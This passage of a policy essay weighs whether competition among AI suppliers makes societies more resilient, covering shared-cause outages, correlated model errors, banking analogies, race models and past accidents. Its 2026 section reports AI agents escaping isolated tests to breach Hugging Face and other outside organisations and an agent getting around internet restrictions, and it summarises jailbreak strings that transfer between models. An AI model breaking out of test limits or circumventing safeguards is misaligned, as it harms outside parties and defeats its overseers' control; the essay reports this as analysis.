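The model's results are mixed on how dangerous it would be for the leader to pause. Both countries keep adding chips during a joint pause, so a follower that secretly resumed would catch up in 12 months if it started at the beginning, 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two. Yet in Gan's example, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months while the follower advances still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6. The follower overtakes the leader during the pause but then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent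 of the leader's speed at the same level and date. The follower could do harm with its temporary lead, so the leader's safety would depend on what AI could do before the final stage.

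## Whether many competing suppliers protect against failure

The sixth premise is that competition makes a society better at withstanding failure. The simplest argument for it is that if one of several rival AI suppliers breaks down, the country still has the others. How much this helps depends on how quickly users can switch and how many weak points the suppliers share.

### Three suppliers and one shared cause

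Redundancy means having more of something than a system needs, so that the system keeps working when a part fails. An airliner with two engines can land on one. A spare helps only if it can take over the job in time, a quality called substitutability, and if whatever stopped the first part hasn't also stopped the spare. Engineers call the failure of several parts from a single cause a common-cause failure. In 2011 the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had 13 emergency diesel generators, and the tsunami left only one supplying power.

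If three AI suppliers each break down in 1 percent of months, and the breakdowns are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same month is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But if a tenth of each supplier's breakdowns come from a shared cause, such as the loss of a cloud host they all use, that cause alone stops all three in 0.1 percent of months, or one in a thousand.

| Number of suppliers | Months in which all fail, if independent | Months in which all fail, if a tenth of breakdowns have a shared cause |
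|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

When a shared cause accounts for a tenth of breakdowns, a second supplier still removes about nine-tenths of total failures, but a third or later one adds almost no further protection. Cutting that share to a twentieth would make total failure half as frequent, which no number of additional suppliers could do.

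The table also assumes that every customer can switch at once. If nobody can switch, breakdowns occur in about 3 percent of months with three suppliers instead of 1 percent with one, though each breakdown affects only a third of customers. The country is still safer because all three suppliers rarely fail at once, but a hospital whose supplier is down gets no help from the others. Switching also requires spare capacity. If one of three equal suppliers stops, each of the others must take on 50 percent more work, so in normal times they can use no more than two-thirds of their machines. Companies in a price war have little reason to pay for idle machines.

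### Outages that crossed company lines

On 18 November 2025 a network failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, took down ChatGPT and OpenAI's video app Sora. Claude and the website of New Jersey's public transport system reportedly had problems too. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) puts the downtime at about five and a half hours. Cloudflare (2025) attributed the failure to a change its engineers had made to database permissions, not to an attack. The change caused the database to write duplicate entries into a file that helps to identify automated visitors. The file doubled in size, and the software that routes traffic crashed because it could not load it. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, but both relied on Cloudflare to carry their traffic.

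Five months earlier, a failure at Google Cloud had disrupted ChatGPT, Claude and many tools for AI developers, according to VentureBeat's *Cloud collapse*. Some Cloudflare services also failed, because Cloudflare kept part of its storage with an outside cloud company. A customer could therefore depend on Google without having a contract with it.

The worst overlap so far came on 3 September 2026. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. Three of Anthropic's leading models had errors, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, so switching from one Claude model to another was not a safe backup. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed its infrastructure, and SpaceXAI blamed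 its Memphis computing centre and apologised to "impacted compute partners". Nobody has established a common cause, and the timing alone does not prove one.

Most disruptions hit one company at a time. The network-testing company Ookla counted 51 days of serious disruption in early 2026, including 39 for Claude and two for ChatGPT, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. A business that used Claude and kept ChatGPT ready could have worked through nearly all of Claude's disruptions. But many businesses have a backup they couldn't readily use. Ticong suggests testing the backup by taking the main model away for a while and seeing whether staff can finish the same task without asking for new access or rebuilding their instructions.

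There are fewer alternatives further down the supply chain. According to figures Corrigan cites, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 31, 24 and 11 percent of the world's cloud market in February 2024. Most commercial AI developers depend on at least one of them, and nearly all of these developers also need chips from TSMC in Taiwan. If production there stopped, services would keep running at first on existing chips, but rival laboratories would all be unable to expand or replace old servers, perhaps for years.

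### The CrowdStrike failure

A market can have many suppliers and still be vulnerable to the failure of one. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again each time they started, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airports, hospitals and government agencies lost the use of computer systems, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days.

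Corrigan cites the failure as an example of relying too much on a few companies and products. That is only partly right, because CrowdStrike had strong competitors, including Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks. Many large organisations had still chosen CrowdStrike, and each tended to run it on most of its computers. Organisations with other products escaped the crash, so a more evenly divided market would have had fewer victims, but it would not have helped a hospital that ran CrowdStrike on every machine.

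Competition may even have added to the danger, because security companies win customers by responding quickly to new threats. CrowdStrike sent this kind of update to everyone at once. It later promised to release such updates in stages, which is cheaper than adding another competitor and lets a fault show up on a small number of machines first.

### Rival models with the same wrong answers

People notice an outage, but they may not notice that two rival models are wrong in the same way. Someone who checks one against the other will take their agreement as confirmation.

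Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, while random choice among three wrong answers would give 33 percent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that pattern holds, the best models will be the least independent checks on each other. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in more than 99 percent of the cases where both failed, although neither company had announced a connection.

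Some wrong answers are tempting to any model, so models will share errors more often than random choice predicts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore uses a higher baseline for each pair of models, based on how often other models picked the same wrong answer to the same question. Across 38 models and ten tests, pairs still failed together more often than this baseline predicts.

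Tieman and Markou also measured how differently models write, using file-compression software, which saves more space when it compresses two texts together if they share patterns. On a scale of shared failure from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum possible), the pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 and the least alike scored 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers predicted almost none of their shared failure. The link with writing patterns is modest, but it held in all ten tests, so a buyer may be able to test a backup for independence instead of assuming that a different brand is enough.

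N-version programming is a method of protecting software against failure in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority result. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 12 language models and 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the average success rate from 88 to 91 percent. Independent failures would have raised it to roughly 95, so voting achieved less than half of the possible gain, and less than a third when one model wrote all the programs.

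*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Part of the shortfall must come from giving weak models an equal vote. But for 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a person who could recognise the right answer would nearly always have found it among the responses.

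Attackers can also exploit weaknesses that models share. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that made those models ignore their safety training, then tried the strings on commercial models. The strings worked in 88 percent of attempts on GPT-3.5 but only 2 percent on Claude 2, so a developer's own choices can still largely protect its customers from a weakness in a rival's model.

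### When everyone takes the same advice

Sharing one algorithm can make firms' decisions worse even when the algorithm works properly. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm uses either its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate left.

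Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 6 and 0 to an employer. A recruiter ranks the best one first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a recruiter and 0.46 for the algorithm. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
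|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 6.56 | 6.51 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.74 | 6.54 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and get 6.54 each, slightly less than the 6.56 they would get if both kept their recruiters. When the firms share a ranking, the one that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it had its own ranking, it would assess the candidates afresh and might correct the first firm's mistake.

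The loss here is tiny, and Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, in a much broader version of the model, the best possible result is never more than twice as good as the one firms reach by choosing for themselves. The proof assumes that advisers are more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The twofold limit weakens if advice is systematically biased, and disappears if the bias can be arbitrarily large. The biased case matters most for resilience, because an algorithm that is wrong about a whole class of people or loans misleads every firm that uses it.

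Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs. Twenty employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of the difference is reasonable, since poorly qualified applicants should do badly everywhere, but applicants whom the models misjudge are also rejected everywhere.

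### What banks show about competition and stability

Economists have argued longest about competition and fragility in banking, where they have many failures to study. Having many banks did not protect the United States in the Depression. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, while none failed in Canada, which had a handful of large banks with branches across the country. Many of the American banks were small, and state laws against branches made them depend on the farms and businesses of one district.

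Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that competition leads banks to take more risk. A bank that expects high profits has a valuable licence, which it loses if it fails. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to earn a bank $30 million or ruin it, and deposit insurance repays the customers if it fails. If the licence is worth $50 million, the bank loses $10 million on average by gambling, because its expected winnings are $15 million and its expected loss from losing the licence is $25 million. If competition cuts the licence's value to $10 million, the bank gains $10 million on average. Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital and paid less to borrow large uninsured sums, a sign that lenders thought them safer.

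John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied in 2005 that borrowers take risks too. A bank with few competitors charges more for loans, which gives businesses a reason to choose riskier projects, so more loans go bad. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo pointed out in 2010 that the lower interest rates that competition brings also reduce the income from good loans, which covers the losses on bad ones. Stability could therefore rise with competition at first and fall later.

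Later studies have not settled whether competition makes banks more likely to fail. In data from 69 countries, Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine found in 2006 that crises were rarer where a few banks dominated, but also rarer where regulators restricted competition less. Concentration is therefore a poor measure of how hard banks compete. In 2016 Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found almost no relationship on average between bank competition and stability. Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck studied a nineteenth-century American rule that required more capital from new banks in towns above 6,000 people. They found that banks in towns that were easier to enter lent more, took more risk and were more likely to fail.

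Keeley's argument depends on someone else bearing the loss, as deposit insurance does for banks. AI companies have no such insurance, and an unreliable one can lose its customers to a rival within days. But a government that considered an AI company too important to fail would be offering something similar. Banks also lend to one another, so one bank's failure can cause others to fail, whereas a ChatGPT outage mostly sends customers to other providers.

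In the banking study closest to the AI question, Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu examined whether banks get into trouble together. They found in 2014 that banks' risks were less alike in countries with more competition, which made their banking systems sturdier. Kim's results suggest that AI models are becoming more alike as they improve, so competition among AI suppliers may not bring the same benefit.

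### Three policies for a more resilient supply

In *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, Sitaraman (2020) argues for limiting concentration because Beijing can put pressure on a few large companies that want Chinese customers more easily than on many smaller ones, some of which would stay out of China or find other suppliers. He concedes that smaller companies might instead be easier to pressure, since large profits might make a company independent and thin margins might push small ones towards China, but he replies that the largest companies were pursuing the Chinese market anyway. American export controls have since closed off part of that market.

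Suppliers that share a cause of failure can fail together, so limits on market concentration would probably help most among cloud companies. Splitting a laboratory in two creates two suppliers that may still rent from the same cloud company and train their models in the same way. More cloud hosts would reduce the dependence on one company, and Corrigan's first policy goal is more competition among providers of computing power.

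Publicly owned AI is a second answer. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the American government to build data centres, run its own cloud, train models for public purposes and hire the necessary engineers, and also to regulate private AI companies like utilities. They argue that years of contracting out have left the government dependent on consultants and less able to judge what it buys. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power, is small and relies partly on private companies.

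A public system would be a useful backup if it did not share the private companies' weak points. One that ran an open-weight model on its own machines, with its own connection to users, would have kept working through the Cloudflare failure. It would still need chips from the same plants, and its model would probably make many of the same mistakes. It would also need spare machines, which a legislature may be as reluctant as a company to pay for when nothing is failing.

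Others would protect large companies, an argument that overlaps with the case for national champions. A large company can afford data centres in many places and a large security staff, and it may depend less on outsiders. Google has its own cloud, designs some of its own chips, trains its own models and distributes them through its own products, while Anthropic relies on other companies for most of these. Google may be a more independent backup for OpenAI than a small laboratory that rents from Microsoft. But a company that owns every layer can lose them all at once, and the 2025 Google Cloud failure also affected Google's rivals.

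Financial regulators have begun to supervise shared suppliers directly, without having to decide how many there should be. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, EU authorities in November 2025 named 19 technology companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to banks and other financial firms. The authorities can now inspect these companies and recommend changes. A similar scheme for AI could start by asking each laboratory which hosts, networks and chip plants it could not do without.

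## Whether a race leaves time to prepare for accidents and misuse

Having several suppliers gives a country some protection when one fails. Supporters of the sixth premise also claim that rivalry gives a society practice under pressure and better tools for defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the opposite, because fast development leaves developers less room to release systems carefully and people less time to adapt. Which side is right depends on whether rivals ever have a reason to slow down and how much they learn when something goes wrong.

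### Why rivals cut corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the model that many later ones start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random ability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its ability minus its caution, wins. If the winner chose a caution of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone. The losers' caution doesn't affect this risk, because their AI never runs.

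A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 know nothing about their own or each other's ability, and both choose a caution of 0.6. If one team lowers its caution by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. A win is worth 0.6, so the team gains 0.006. It already wins half the time, and those wins become slightly more dangerous, so it also loses 0.005. Because the gain is larger, both teams have reason to lower their caution until it reaches 0.5, where gain and loss are equal and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With n teams, each chooses a caution of µ / (e·n), up to a maximum of 1.

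The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams raises the risk in these cases, but it can lower the risk if ability matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own ability. This is because only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

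The risk of disaster is higher when every team's ability is known than when none is. When abilities are known, the winner's caution equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of hostility between teams. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a fully hostile rival therefore chooses a caution of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. This creates a tension between the second premise and the sixth, because firms that are nearly level have the most reason to innovate in the economists' models but the most reason to skip precautions in this one.

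### When rivals can see each other

In Armstrong's model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add chance to a race between two states and vary how decisive a small lead is. A state that is half a point ahead might win 62 percent of the time in a race that is not very decisive, and 99 percent of the time in one that is ten times as decisive.

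More decisive races are usually more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in ability, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless luck matters so little that small leads nearly settle the race, so public knowledge of everyone's ability is usually safer than private knowledge. The lead among AI laboratories changes often, which suggests that their race is not very decisive. If that continues, more openness about their abilities should lower the risk.

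Ignorance of a rival's progress helped drive the race for the atomic bomb. Manhattan Project scientists feared that Germany would finish first, though the German programme never came close. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Some of the project's scientists, including Edward Teller, also worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations showed that this was very improbable, but Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the worry lasted until after the first test.

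States may find it even harder to judge a rival's AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and that tests of it are unreliable. In a crisis, two governments could each believe they were ahead.

A longer lead can also increase the risk of an accident. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a moderately hostile laggard holds off on deploying a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But when the two sides are bitter enemies, a wider gap makes an accident more likely because the laggard has less to lose by taking risks. Export controls that widen the American lead could therefore raise the chance of an accident in China if the two governments become hostile enough.

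### When danger itself slows the race

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's changes. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm goes beyond what that knowledge covers.

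Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 10 percent. Safety knowledge advances at half that speed. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety knowledge.

- If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains half of 20 percent and loses half of 10, or 5 percent a year on balance. If the risk of disaster is below 5 percent a year, they cannot hold the slower pace.
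- A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up half of 20, or 10 percent a year. If the risk is above 10 percent, slowing pays even then, and permanent racing breaks down.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, either racing or keeping pace can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

More danger thus makes restraint easier, as long as the firms know about the danger. They also have to know about each other's progress, because laboratories use models internally before releasing them, and a firm could use that time to build a lead in secret. If the risk is 7 percent a year and firms discount future profits at 15 percent, then under the formulas the slower pace can hold even when each firm sees the other's progress almost five years late. At a risk of 5.2 percent, the longest delay that still allows restraint is about five months. Inspectors who can see unreleased models therefore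 matter most when the danger is only just large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

The firms in this model care only about their profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would slow down sooner.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* for two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. If governments think a loss of control would be much worse than losing to the rival, pausing is in each one's own interest. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. When one is far ahead, it may pause while the other races on, hoping to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues accept that conditions for a moratorium currently look limited. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven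 authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. A catastrophe would hurt a player whether that player or its rival caused it, so its size cancels out when the player decides whether to move first, leaving only the fear of coming second. This is the same disagreement described earlier, about whether one side's restraint can change what the other does.

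### The case for learning by doing

In all these models, speed comes at the expense of safety. Supporters of fast release reply that people learn to handle a technology by using it. OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, releasing systems step by step so that users find faults and society can adjust before the next, stronger version. A laboratory cannot foresee everything that millions of users will try. If it kept its systems private for five years and then released the result, the public would have had no practice.

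Jackson accepts part of this. He writes that experiments fail, and that a series of small failures that do little damage may be a good sign, because it shows that firms are learning what they need to know. But he worries about how much harm firms will cause as they learn. Trial and error works well when a failure is small, when people notice it, and when they have time to correct the cause before the next one. A fast race can undermine all three conditions, because firms put more powerful systems into more places before the reports on the last failure are finished.

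Commercial aviation is probably the best example of an industry that learned from its accidents while its firms competed hard. Independent investigators publish the cause of each crash, and every manufacturer and airline can act on it. Since 1976, American pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs. Airlines compete on fares and routes, but not by keeping the causes of crashes to themselves. Governments had to impose much of this arrangement, which did not come from competition.

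Capable AI can also help defenders directly. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a two-year contest among teams that built AI systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The contest was a useful kind of rivalry, with a prize, a common test and an agreement that the finalists would release their systems for anyone to use.

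Finding a software flaw protects people only if they install the fix. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack spread through computers that still lacked it and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The attackers used a tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly built for spying and then lost. The agency had known of the flaw for years but hadn't told Microsoft because it wanted to keep using it against foreign targets. Competition between states had left computers open to attack, including those of America's allies.

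Open models trail closed ones in hacking skills by roughly four to seven months, so defenders have that long to prepare. If all developers speed up equally, defenders and attackers both get better tools sooner, but the gap stays the same. A hospital that needs nine months to install a security fix is no safer, and would gain more from a technician who can install it in three.

### Three accidents in earlier races

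Britain built two reactors at Windscale to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. By 1957 the government also wanted a hydrogen bomb before a test ban could prevent one, and hoped it would persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again. Engineers altered the fuel to get more bomb material out of the reactors, which reduced the margin of safety. In October 1957 one of the reactors caught fire and burned for days before workers put it out with water. Filters on the chimneys caught much of the radioactive dust. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on fitting them, though colleagues had mocked them as a folly. The authorities had milk from farms across the district poured away for several weeks.

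Britain closed both reactors and in 1960 set up an inspectorate for nuclear installations. But Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, withheld the inquiry's full report, partly because he feared it would harm his negotiations with Washington. The report stayed secret until 1988. So the rivalry that had hurried the engineers also limited what others could learn from their mistakes.

On 27 January 1967 the American astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died during a ground test for the first crewed Apollo flight. Fire swept through a cabin filled with pure oxygen, and the pressure inside held the inward-opening hatch shut. Investigators found many faults in design and workmanship. President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade, and the schedule had left little time to reconsider decisions.

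NASA then stopped crewed flights for 20 months. It fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. It still landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969. The case supports both sides of the argument, since the race probably contributed to the fire but also funded a thorough redesign.

Valentin Bondarenko, a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber in 1961, and the Soviet Union kept his death secret until 1986. American engineers had already seen oxygen fires, so news of his death might not have saved the Apollo 1 crew. But the Soviet Union would have warned the Americans if the two countries had been partners instead of rivals.

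The Soviet biological weapons programme allowed the least public learning from its accidents. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores. At least 66 people died, though Emery-Xu and colleagues put the toll above 100. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning such weapons, so officials could not admit the cause and blamed tainted meat. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it before the next shift started. By his account the programme moved production elsewhere and kept growing. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

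Three accidents cannot show how often races cause disasters, and officials also hurry without foreign rivals. In 1986 NASA managers launched the shuttle Challenger despite engineers' warnings about the cold, though they faced no Soviet deadline. The three accidents are better evidence of what happens afterwards. NASA had to explain itself to Congress and the press, and it changed its spacecraft within two years. British officials changed their institutions but hid the details, and Soviet officials hid the accident itself. AI companies today have no general duty to publish information about accidents, as airlines must, so much depends on what they choose to disclose.

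### The record of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case. A laboratory's mistakes can therefore harm companies that had no part in its decisions. These reports do not prove that rivalry was to blame, because a developer with no competitors can also set up a test badly.

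Anthropic's safety policy offers clearer evidence that rivalry weakens caution. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of its position in the race. It dropped the promise in February, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In Armstrong's formula for a race in which everybody's ability is known, the leader's caution also depends on the size of its lead.

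Laboratories have still stopped work voluntarily. For two weeks in August, according to Axios, OpenAI paused training of models intended for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic halted some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and their use with outside tools. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

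A company can therefore stop for weeks without a law or an agreement, which counts against the view that competition makes any pause impossible. But these pauses came after accidents. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it at the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework, though it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. Its competitors did not wait, and Google announced a new frontier model at the end of September, days after OpenAI's second pause.

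Fudenberg and Koh write that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call in September for a slower pace across the industry. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies from newcomers. That suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that only the richest laboratories could meet would also benefit them commercially.

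A company can have a less cynical reason to ask for a rule that it does not follow alone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner. It accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the accumulated danger by about 0.083, where 0.1 means roughly a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the delay.

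As a result, the racing laboratories take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, as in Gan's earlier model, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 6 percent. A rule that allowed at most a year's delay would lower the chance to 47 percent. One laboratory that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its competitors would slow only part of the way.

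These numbers illustrate the argument and do not estimate real risks. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The model therefore cannot show that AI development is dangerous, only how much difference a shared rule might make if the danger is large and preparation takes time.

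On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. It is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model it would not slow the race, because a laboratory would gain as much from speeding up as before. Audits could still lower the risk by making laboratories more careful, but some of the benefit might be lost. If each of the three laboratories had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, they would put more of the rest into research, and the risk would fall only from 75 percent to about 54.

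Gan also considers a case in which laboratories immediately publish every advance in capability. No laboratory could then get ahead of the others, so they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals would also read what they published. A government that wants to keep the gains from its research at home would be unlikely to accept this way of making the race safer.

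### Resilience as a way to win

Jackson instead assumes that some AI accidents will happen whatever developers do. He argues, as the first section described, that a country that arrives late but handles the damage better can end up ahead. He finds that the American and Chinese AI strategies both include measures against risk, but neither presents a general ability to manage risk as a competitive advantage.

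Many of his proposals concern the users of AI rather than its developers, so they need not slow the laboratories. A company can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake produces ten unwanted deliveries instead of ten thousand. A power company can keep the ability to run its network without AI. Owners of data centres can install equipment that isolates one customer's misbehaving system without shutting down everyone else's. Local emergency services can find out now, before an emergency, whether they have the legal power to disconnect such a system.

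Such preparations have a weakness that markets alone will not correct. A firm that protects itself can still suffer from a careless supplier's accidents, so it may decide that protection is not worth the money. Jackson recalls that researchers found the same problem in protecting power and transport networks after the attacks of September 2001, and recommended that companies act together. Competition also gives each firm a reason to cut spending on protection first.

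His central illustration has a leader, a runner-up that starts later, and a runner-up's costs that are 5 percent lower. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year and the runner-up starts three years after the leader. If the leader's yearly costs are c, the runner-up has accumulated as much as the leader after t years, counted from the leader's start, when

(100 − c) · t = (100 − 0.95c) · (t − 3)

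| Leader's yearly costs | Leader's yearly gain | Runner-up's yearly gain | Years until the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 9.7 |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | 18 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 63 |
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 243 |

When costs nearly equal benefits, cutting costs by 5 percent more than triples the yearly gain, and the runner-up soon makes up for three lost years. When costs are 20 and the yearly gain is 80, the same percentage cut adds only 1 to the gain, and even a runner-up that halved its costs would need 27 years to catch up. If costs exceeded benefits, the leader would from the start be losing money and be behind a country without AI.

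The quick overtaking also assumes that the leader's accidents do not hurt the runner-up while it waits, though Jackson mentions in a note that they might. If a tenth of the leader's costs of 98 fell on the runner-up in each of the first three years, it would overtake after about ten years instead of four. Preparations that cost 2 a year are worthwhile when they save 4.9, as in the top row, but not when they save 1, as in the bottom row.

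Jackson's argument therefore depends on the costs of AI being close to its benefits, and nobody has a reliable figure for either. He says that resilience matters more as the risks grow, and that in favourable futures it mainly protects profits. CrowdStrike's faulty update, the most expensive software failure of recent years, did not involve AI and cost American firms more than $5 billion by the estimates he cites. When Jackson published his paper on 6 July 2026, the known AI incidents had been fairly cheap and had mostly hurt the organisations that caused them. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed attacks on outsiders. The damage companies have reported since is still small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars the largest developers are investing each year. If the returns they expect are anywhere near right, a country that gave up three years of AI for slightly better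 protection would take decades to make up the loss.
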